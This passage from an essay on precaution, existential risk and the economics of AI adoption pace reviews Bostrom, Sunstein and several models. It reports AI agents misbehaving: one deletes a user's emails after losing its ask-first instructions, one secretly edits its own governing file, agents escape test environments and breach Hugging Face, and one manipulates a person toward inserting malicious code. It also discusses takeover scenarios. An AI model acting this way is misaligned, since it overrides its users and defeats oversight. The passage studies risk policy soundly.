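The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known proponent of this objection. He argues that a strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because regulation creates risks too. In *Maximin* (2020), he says that choosing the option with the least bad worst case is generally a terrible rule for regulators, because they would give up large and likely benefits to avoid remote dangers. He finds the rule more attractive when the worst case is so bad that it is worth avoiding even at low odds, when the risk has a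 fat tail, or when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he would hesitate if avoiding the danger were very expensive or meant giving up a chance of extraordinary gains.

AI fits both halves of that description. Its worst case may be very bad and has an unknown probability, but AI might also cure diseases. Sunstein's conditions therefore favour precautions that sacrifice little, such as isolating test environments, much more clearly than a long halt. Taleb and colleagues accused him of failing, in an earlier article, to separate thin tails from fat ones and local harm from global ruin. *Maximin*, however, deals with fat tails. They still disagree about whether, when ruin is possible, it matters how much a precaution sacrifices. Sunstein's position is stronger, because a precaution can also carry a risk of ruin.

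### Bostrom's black ball

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. He argued that people learned to handle floods, epidemics and wars through repeated experience, but that nobody can learn to handle extinction this way. For such risks, he called it "unworkable" to watch what happens, limit the damage and learn from it. A robustness-first approach handles its failures in roughly this way.

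Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) explains why a reassuring safety analysis may not be enough. Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their calculation is seriously flawed. If it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the experts' figure. Experts do make serious errors, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did when they badly underestimated its force. Anyone who claims that a powerful AI system has a tiny chance of causing disaster therefore needs to say how likely that claim is to be wrong.

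The same paper shows how much the stakes depend on the value given to future lives. Bostrom assumes that they count as much as present ones and estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. Many people reject that assumption, but the case for caution holds without it. About 8 billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

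In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a drawn ball can't go back in the urn. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would probably have failed, because other scientists would have found the method, and some of the people who knew it would have used it.

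Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He argues that the world is vulnerable because states can't reliably stop individuals from doing dangerous things or coordinate on global problems, and because a few people would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

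Nuclear weapons are hard to build because bomb material is scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend open AI, expect attempts to keep AI in a few hands to fail because AI has no such bottleneck. Bostrom thinks the scarcity was lucky, and that without it nuclear weapons would have been a black ball. If both are right, and some future AI system lets a small group kill millions, restriction will not hold for long and society will have to depend on resilient defences, which might not be enough.

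Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with black balls would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. The objection that precaution is dangerous is strongest here, because a worldwide surveillance system in the hands of a tyrant might be impossible to remove, and a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. People who raise this objection accept the argument about ruin and apply it to surveillance as well.

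### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to open-ended AI in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Open-ended systems keep producing results that are new to people but that they can learn from. Safety tests normally examine a finished model, but an open-ended agent keeps changing, so a test can cover only the kinds of results it has produced so far.

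They express this with a measure of expected harm. Let h be the harm that an output does, and let M be everything an observer has learned by time t. The risk that this observer assigns to a later output, number t′, is

R(t, t′) = E[h(output t′) | M],

which means the average harm the observer expects, given what the observer knows at time t. The output counts as acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a limit, ε. The certificate fails if

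there are times t < t′ < t* such that R(t, t′) ≤ ε and R(t, t*) > ε.

An AI system's outputs can be within a limit on expected damage soon after the system is tested and exceed it later. Suppose the system designs industrial chemicals, and the limit is $1,000 of expected damage per design. The early designs are variants of known paints and have an expected damage of $200 each. Design 5,000 belongs to an unfamiliar family of compounds and has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, so its expected damage is $10,000. A certificate based on the paints is not useful evidence about the risk of this design.

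The inequality as written describes a fairly benign case, because the observer can already tell that the later output would be too risky. A worse case is one where the observer expects little harm and is wrong. Novelty makes that mistake more likely, because some later outputs will be harder to predict.

The inequality defines a failure but does not prove that one will occur. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge this for a parallel condition on alignment, saying that novelty and learnability alone do not imply it. A system could keep composing surprising music without hurting anyone. The argument also depends on the premise that the system can do something dangerous, which is easy to believe if it controls a bank account or a laboratory but hard to believe if it only composes music.

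Their examples come from OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own accounts. One OpenClaw agent had instructions to ask before acting, but lost them when it compressed its working memory, and began deleting its user's emails. The user could not stop it remotely. Another reportedly set up a nightly task that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Both agents changed after someone had last checked them. Neither incident came close to ruin, so they are evidence that certificates can become outdated, but not that catastrophe follows when they do.

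Sheth and colleagues also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. They give no proof, and the claim is probably false as a general rule. A faster and more accurate checker would let a system produce as many new designs as before with fewer dangerous ones. Their claim is a reasonable description of what happens when checking does not improve. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users and over 5,400 add-on skills in its registry, and a security audit identified 512 vulnerabilities in those skills.

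The paper's recommendations are milder than its subtitle, which says that safety must come before deployment. Systems could explore freely in art and games but would be restricted where failures could be severe or irreversible. Developers could keep exploration close to behaviour they know to be safe, or limit how much each output may differ from the last. They would also keep testing for as long as the system runs, and its certificate would expire after a certain amount of change rather than on a certain date. These measures would slow down some discoveries, because the designs furthest from anything known would have to wait.

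### Danger needs less reliability than usefulness

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* columnists John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor argued that unreliable AI systems can still be dangerous. According to an account by India's chief economic adviser in *Mint*, Burn-Murdoch observed that an AI system could be dangerous if it succeeded at hacking tasks about half the time, but to replace human workers it would have to be right nearly all the time, across many kinds of work. O'Connor inferred that companies may have built something already capable of harm but not yet reliable enough to be useful in many fields.

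The difference comes from who has to deal with the failures. An accountant can't use software that gets half the invoices wrong, because somebody has to find and correct the errors. A criminal who fails to break into one company tries the next. If each attempt is independent and has a 5% chance of success, a criminal who attacks 100 companies has a 99.4% chance of breaking into at least one.

O'Connor asks whether AI companies should therefore compete on reliability instead of ability. According to the column in Mint, however, making useful tasks succeed more often does nothing to make dangerous ones fail. This is right, and it may understate the problem, since a more reliable agent would also carry out dangerous tasks more reliably. Model reliability reduces accidents, but preventing misuse takes separate safeguards.

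The asymmetry is weaker for the largest disasters. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, the philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) argues that the gap between what AI agents can do and what they can do reliably currently protects people against a sudden AI takeover, though he does not expect the gap to last. A takeover would take many steps. If it took 20, each with a 90% chance of success, an attempt would succeed only 12% of the time, and a failed step might alert the people who could stop it. But if nobody reacted to the failures, 20 independent attempts would have a better than 90% chance of producing at least one success, so unreliability protects people only if they notice failed attempts and respond.

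### Is catastrophe too speculative to govern policy?

Many people reject the argument because they think the catastrophe is imaginary. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Carl Franzen (2026) is more concerned that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* argues that extravagant worst cases distract from more immediate risks, and that AI depends on electricity, cooling and chips that people can cut off. They can, but they will do so only when they know something is wrong, and OpenAI took days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

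Two AI researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, Alessandro Di Nuovo and Samuele Vinanzi, give more specific reasons, which Digi24's *Poate IA să distrugă omenirea?* reports in Romanian. Making a dangerous pathogen takes trained people handling materials in a laboratory, and nuclear power stations' control systems are generally not connected to the internet. An AI system would therefore need a human accomplice, and the villain would then be human. These facts help show how hard the catastrophe would be to cause, but a human accomplice would not make the deaths any less permanent. The same article also describes an August 2026 experiment in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented online identities in a failed attempt to pressure someone into adding malicious code to a program.

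Others think the danger is considerable. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim at full control. Those are very large differences, because the missing behaviors are what would have made the breach a takeover.

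All these figures are personal judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that most experts who warn of extinction say the risk is unclear and cannot be ruled out, but do not call it highly probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts published in February, also found opinion divided on loss of control. The measurements that might settle the matter are unreliable. Mint, citing the report, notes that a model can top a benchmark by memorising or gaming it.

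Saying that the probability is low does not answer the argument from ruin. If Hubinger's figure is 100 times too high, the chance is still about 0.1%, or 8 million expected deaths among people now alive. A critic who disputes the probability would have to show that it is close to zero, as physicists did when they showed that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. The points about laboratories and power stations are a start, but they address only some routes to disaster.

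A better form of the reply is that anyone free to invent probabilities can justify anything. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outweighs the certain death of 9 million people, and nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. This reply addresses the argument because it challenges the method, not just a number. It is most convincing against dangers for which there is no evidence. For AI, there is evidence of several steps towards a permanent loss of human control: agents have escaped from test environments, broken into other companies' systems and worked together without permission. There is no evidence of the last step, in which people permanently fail to regain control. Reasonable people disagree most about how much weight to give the early steps.

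Uncertainty may also be compatible with moderate action. The 1992 Rio Declaration, the standard statement of the precautionary principle in international law, says only that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that states therefore already have a duty, based on the right to life, to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. Lawyers dispute how far the principle is binding, but even a binding duty to take cost-effective measures would require much less than the near-certainty of safety that Taleb and colleagues demand.

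### When caution is the danger

One of the better replies to Bostrom's argument comes from his own work, which counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops its technology much further, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. It can save fuel by hovering, but it will crash when the fuel runs out, so its best chance is to burn more fuel and reach orbit. A permanent ban on advanced AI could be a mistake of this kind. Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, can favour building a technology as well as stopping it.

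He also warns that institutions that try to prevent hypothetical disasters can easily make matters worse, by using the threat to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects to maxipok itself, arguing that people can improve the long-term future in many ways besides preventing catastrophe, and that focusing only on prevention can lead to harmful decisions. This is a good reason not to let ruin decide every question, but it doesn't justify accepting a risk of ruin that people could avoid with little sacrifice.

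Delay can also do irreversible harm, because if AI would lead to a cure, people will die of the disease while regulators wait. This only partly answers the argument from ruin, since a society that loses those people can still correct its policy, whereas an extinct one can't. But the deaths still have to be weighed against the reduction in risk. Suppose that AI would prevent 600,000 deaths a year. A year's delay would then lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.0075% chance of killing everyone now alive, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate would expect a useful year of safety research to lower the risk by far more than that, while someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a million should oppose the delay.

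## Economic models of how fast to proceed when harms are unknown

Delaying a technology is worthwhile only if something useful happens during the delay. Economists have modelled whether to delay technologies that may turn out to be harmful. Their advice ranges from rapid adoption to waiting decades, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover the harm. This can happen through learning by waiting, where time and research reveal the harm before anyone uses the technology, or learning by doing, where people discover it by using the technology.

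### A choice over two years

Suppose an AI system could be useful for two years. If it is harmless, it yields 10 a year (in millions of dollars, say). There is a 10% chance that it is harmful, in which case it does damage L once and its owner withdraws it. Using it now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × L = 18 − 0.1L.

If waiting a year would reveal whether the system would cause the damage, the owner could avoid that damage by giving up the first year's benefit. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the owner should use the system now only if L is below 90.

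If people can learn whether the system is harmful only by using it, there is no benefit to waiting. Starting a year late would be worth 9 − 0.1L, which is always 9 less than starting now. The choice is then between starting now and never starting, and starting now is worthwhile as long as L is below 180. For damage between 90 and 180, the right decision therefore depends entirely on how people learn about the harm.

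A small trial can be better than either. Suppose the owner gives the system to a tenth of its customers in the first year, and that this reveals whether it is harmful while limiting any damage to a tenth of L. The trial is worth 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 0.1L = 9.9 − 0.01L, which is more than full use is worth once L exceeds 90 and stays positive until L reaches 990. But a small trial may miss a rare fault, and some damage doesn't shrink with the number of customers.

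### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones leaves learning out. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), society knows the risk and has to decide how much of it to accept. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. If society uses AI for T years and then stops, its expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption today and u is the well-being that people get from consumption. The first factor is the chance of surviving. Welfare is highest if society stops when

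v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra goods. With g/δ at 10, society should keep using AI until v reaches 10.

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is about one in three. If the benefit falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v, so society should never start.

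Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, note that Jones's answer also depends on whether well-being has an upper limit. Under the logarithmic assumption, well-being has no limit, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. If the coefficient is 2, well-being is limited, and even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven. Nobody has observed how people value consumption 55 times today's, so the model is more useful for identifying the source of the disagreement than for settling it. It also leaves out the possibility that people make the technology safer. In a related model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, existential risk rises with consumption at first, then falls once society puts enough research into reducing it.

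### When waiting reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman, who are economists at MIT, add learning. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses across the economy. If µ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then for as long as nothing happens

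dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ).

The probability that a disaster is coming, µ, falls as time passes without one. In the example, µ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, µ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. It falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does.

A sector that is using the new technology when disaster strikes has a chance η of being unable to switch back, and then suffers the damage for ever. In the version they calculate, a sector should adopt the technology when

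Q_N − Q_O > µλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_O and Q_N are the sector's output with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are the growth rates of that output, ρ is society's discount rate, and D is the damage as a multiple of Q_N. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose.

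In the least dangerous sector, D is 1. If η is 50%, the chance of being trapped this year is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If ρ is 4% and g_O is 2%, the old technology's future output is worth 50 times this year's. The expected loss is 0.5% of 50 years' output, or a quarter of a year's output, so the sector should wait until the new technology is at least 25% better than the old one.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start out equally good, so waiting sacrifices little at first. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, under their rule no sector adopts it for about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the first sectors adopt it after about 9 years, but full adoption takes almost 60. A technology that was already much more useful than the old one would spread sooner in the less dangerous sectors.

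A better technology takes longer to spread everywhere because damage grows along with the technology's abilities. In the most dangerous sector, where D is 5, the future damage in excess of output is worth about 286 times this year's output at the slower growth rate and 2,000 times at the faster one. Most of that difference comes from setting the discount rate at 4%, barely above the faster growth rate of 3.8%, so that damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. With a discount rate of 6%, the figures would be about 118 and 182.

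Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that the right numbers are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if rules prevented misuse. Another of their results depends less on the numbers. Firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt it first. Disinformation, for instance, may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in every sector. A cruder policy bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free. They prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage and the sectors are otherwise alike.

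### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that a technology's dangers become known even while nobody is using it. He calls this "lab learning" and builds a two-period model without it. In the model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so nobody learns of the harm without some adoption.

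Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the harm if AI turns out to be harmful, and µ the probability that it is. If people can reverse adoption and both periods count equally, full adoption is best when

µ ≤ 2b/(d + b).

Otherwise society should not adopt AI at all. The two-year example above follows this rule. With b at 10 and µ at 10%, adoption is worthwhile until d reaches 190, or equivalently until L, the harm minus the first year's benefit, reaches 180. If nobody could learn from experience, the limit on d would be 100. Being able to stop after one bad year almost doubles the harm worth risking, so even a pessimist who expects a loss in the first year may want to go ahead.

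The answer changes if adoption is irreversible. Suppose the benefit b is 10, the probability of harm µ is 10% and the size of the harm d is 100, so that the expected harm equals the benefit. Full adoption and waiting are then both worth zero on average. Now suppose half the economy adopts AI in the first year, which breaks even on average. There is a 5% chance that the harm comes to light, leaving the adopters stuck with a loss of 45 in the second year. Otherwise, the probability of harm falls to about 5.3%, and expanding to the whole economy is worth about 4.7. On average, starting with half is worth 2.25.

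With these payoffs, full adoption is best only if d is below 55. Between 55 and about 119, society should start with part of the economy, and above that it should not start. (The conditions printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript differ somewhat, but they do not follow from its own payoffs, which are the basis of the figures here.)

Gans is mainly concerned with harms like those people feared from earlier information technology, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. His case for speed holds for products that a firm can withdraw after a year of moderate damage. It doesn't extend to a technology that might cause its worst harm before anyone can react, because people would discover such a harm through use only by suffering it. He also argues that a delay needs policies to ensure the research happens, which supporters of a pause should take seriously.

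The breach of Hugging Face doesn't fit either assumption neatly, because OpenAI was only testing its agents when they did the damage. Testing a system in a laboratory can also amount to using it if the system can act on the outside world.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A model published in June 2026 allows for learning in both ways at once. A firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down, so scaling up may lock in the harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains disproportionately from success or doesn't bear the full consequences of failure. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

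Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, propose a cap on how far a firm can scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the firm itself with the information it has, and revises the cap as evidence arrives.

For example, a regulator might let an AI agent have up to 10,000 users this year and 100,000 next year if no serious fault appears. Suppose the firm stops at 2,000. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that persuades it to slow down should also persuade the regulator. Society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the pace directly. No policy can guarantee a better result, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator's own choice is the best available.

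Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds however the firm learns and however much more it likes risk than the regulator does. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to abandon it partway through. A tax on scaling can give the regulator such a reason, because it may make the firm stop before reaching a level the regulator considers safe.

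The guarantee has limits. The regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is harmful, and if that probability is wrong, the cap will be wrong too. A cap also can't help when firms are too cautious, as the suppliers of plastic for medical implants were when they feared lawsuits. The regulator also needs a way to measure scale. Users are fairly easy to count, but their number may be a poor measure, because one agent with access to a payment system may do more harm than a million chatbots.

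The paper takes no position on whether AI needs a speed limit yet. It describes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them had taught people a great deal. That judgment is reasonable, but it relies on knowing how things turned out, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears.

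### Promising both safety and speed

People who propose slowing down AI usually promise that the danger will stay low and that the delay will be short enough to keep rivals from overtaking. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep both promises, given that nobody knows how much protection safety research provides.

His example uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, going from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the deadline allows a delay of 12 months. The ceiling limits the risk to about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% a month in total.

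The danger at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where F measures how capable the best model is. The first term, h, is the monthly danger of having such a model in operation. The second, k, is the danger of each step to a stronger model, so it counts for more per month when progress is faster. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each addition of about 0.69 halves the danger.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, S would grow by 0.236 a month and reach that level in 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the example assumes, the company can't keep both promises under any policy.

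Gan then describes a policy that can keep them if research is somewhat more productive than that minimum. For the first year, the company stops making its models more capable and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the schedule takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level the chance of losing control is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

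Better evidence would greatly reduce the value lost to safety work. If the government could be sure that research was at least as productive as assumed, the company could spend seven and a half months on safety first and then keep serving customers. This would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would again be about 8%.

Slowing AI development can raise the chance of disaster if safety research achieves nothing in the extra time. In that case, a rule that stretched development to 30 months by limiting the computing power used to improve models would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in operation for longer. A 12-month pause at the very start would instead lower it by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the pause and the company would later pass through the dangerous stages faster. The pause's benefit depends on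 the assumption that a step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when a company takes it quickly.

A monthly ceiling also offers less protection than it appears to. A danger of 4.9% a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of disaster, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy has a much lower total risk because the danger stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

The policy also works only if lessons from today's models apply to much stronger ones. If half of the knowledge becomes useless, a year of early research is no longer enough at the assumed productivity. Gan calls the magnitudes judgements, not estimates, and cites other forecasts that put the risk from AI at 25% or at 5% to 10%. The arithmetic is most useful for identifying what a government would need to measure before promising both safety and speed.

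### Safety rules for the wrong firm

These models treat the developer as a single firm, but most AI products pass through several. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. The developer raises safety from zero to some level s₀, and the specialist then raises it to s₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. If they share it equally, and revenue and costs are measured in suitable units, their profits are

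developer: s₁/2 − s₀²
specialist: s₁/2 − (s₁ − s₀)².

Without regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The developer can then do nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the standard, and the specialist raises safety only to 0.49. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005.

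The drop in safety is tiny in this example, but Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist lowers safety. Suitable standards for both firms raise it. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25.

The firms would not do this voluntarily. Once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist could make 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75, and the developer would regret its investment. The standards let each firm rely on the other, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

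Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 games in which firms invest in both performance and safety. In some games, standards for both firms raised safety and performance together, but firms tend to invest less in performance when work on safety makes performance more expensive to improve. The model also assumes that customers can recognise safety and will pay for it. If a harm falls on outsiders, standards would still raise safety, but the firms would be less likely to profit from the standards.

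### How the assumptions shape the advice

The table compares what each model assumes with what follows from it.

| Model | How people learn about the harm | Can they reverse the use? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | They know the yearly risk from the start | Not after extinction | Use AI until the risk outweighs further growth, which may mean 40 years or not at all |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Only in some sectors | Start with the least dangerous sectors and expand slowly |
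| Gans | By using the technology | Yes in one version, no in the other | Adopt fully if reversible and the expected harm is not too large; otherwise start with a part or not at all |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By waiting and by using it | No | Cap the pace and revise the cap as evidence arrives |
| Gan | They know the danger but not how well safety research works | Not after losing control | Do safety research first, if it is productive enough |
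| Laufer and colleagues | No learning; the firms choose how safe to be | Not considered | Set standards for both the developer and the specialist |

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans less than their conclusions suggest. An AI tool that drafts letters is easy to withdraw, and its faults show up in use, so Gans's case for speed applies. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that reorganise their teaching around AI and may be unable to go back. A single pace for all AI would be wrong for one of these cases.

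### Probabilities without a sound basis

Every model that weighs an unknown harm needs a probability for that harm. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing AI policy on estimates of catastrophe. They say forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as insurers do for car crashes, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path. Forecasters have neither for human extinction by AI, and a good record of forecasting elections doesn't make up for this. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction by AI before 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38%.

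The models' dependence on an assumed probability of disaster is a serious problem. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% by doubling a figure from a survey of AI experts, to allow for disasters short of extinction. If the right number were 2%, the least dangerous sector could adopt the new technology once it was 2.5% better than the old one, instead of 25%.

But an owner who refuses to name a probability still has to choose. In the two-year example, suppose that L is 500 and a year of waiting would reveal whether the system is harmful. Using the system now makes sense only if the chance of harm is below about 2%, so an owner who goes ahead is acting as if the chance is that low. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat a guess as a measurement, but a decision to allow the technology also rests on a guess about the chance of harm.

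Some methods try to avoid using probabilities. Under the maximin rule that Sunstein criticises, the owner in the example would wait even if L were 1, since the worst result of waiting is zero. The minimax regret rule is less extreme. Under this rule, the owner makes the choice with the smaller possible regret. Someone who waits when the system is harmless regrets losing 10, and someone who uses a harmful system regrets losing L, so the owner should wait if L is above 10. Someone who thought the chance of harm was 50%, which is very high, would make the same choice.

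The newer models make more limited use of worst cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo need no probabilities for what a firm might know or want, but they still need a probability that the technology is harmful. Instead of forecasting how productive safety research will be, Gan uses a minimum productivity that the government is confident the research will exceed. This minimum is easier to defend than a forecast, but somebody still has to justify it, and nobody has yet measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

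It is often more useful to work out when the disagreement matters. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of harm in the two-year example at 3% and another at 0.38%. If waiting reveals the truth, the first would use the system now when the damage, L, is below about 320, and the second when it is below about 2,600. They therefore disagree about whether to wait only when L is between those figures.

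## How developers, governments and insurers strike the balance

A developer about to release a model has no agreed probability of disaster to put into these formulas, so the largest companies instead test what the model can do.

### Capability thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer names in advance, along with the safeguards a model will need once it reaches that level. OpenAI has published its thresholds in a Preparedness Framework since December 2023. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

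- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

A model at the next level down, High, needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development as well.

Capability thresholds let a company act before any harm occurs without having to forecast that harm. Testers check whether the model can break into a browser and don't have to estimate how many criminals would use it to do so. But a company that wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that the model falls just below the threshold, much as some French firms stopped at 49 employees to avoid regulations that applied at 50.

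Once a model passes a threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil platform after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A safety case for AI can rely on defences outside the model, such as a network that would contain the model if it misbehaved, so safety cases suit a robustness-first approach. They are also a form of prevention, since the system stays off the market until the argument holds.

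### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Separately, after the breach of Hugging Face, it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back a large training run for future models until 28 August.

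By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks on known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, opening a file in a well-protected browser was enough to let Astra take over the computer.

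OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra anyway is structured like a safety case. Its main claim, that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, depends on two smaller claims.

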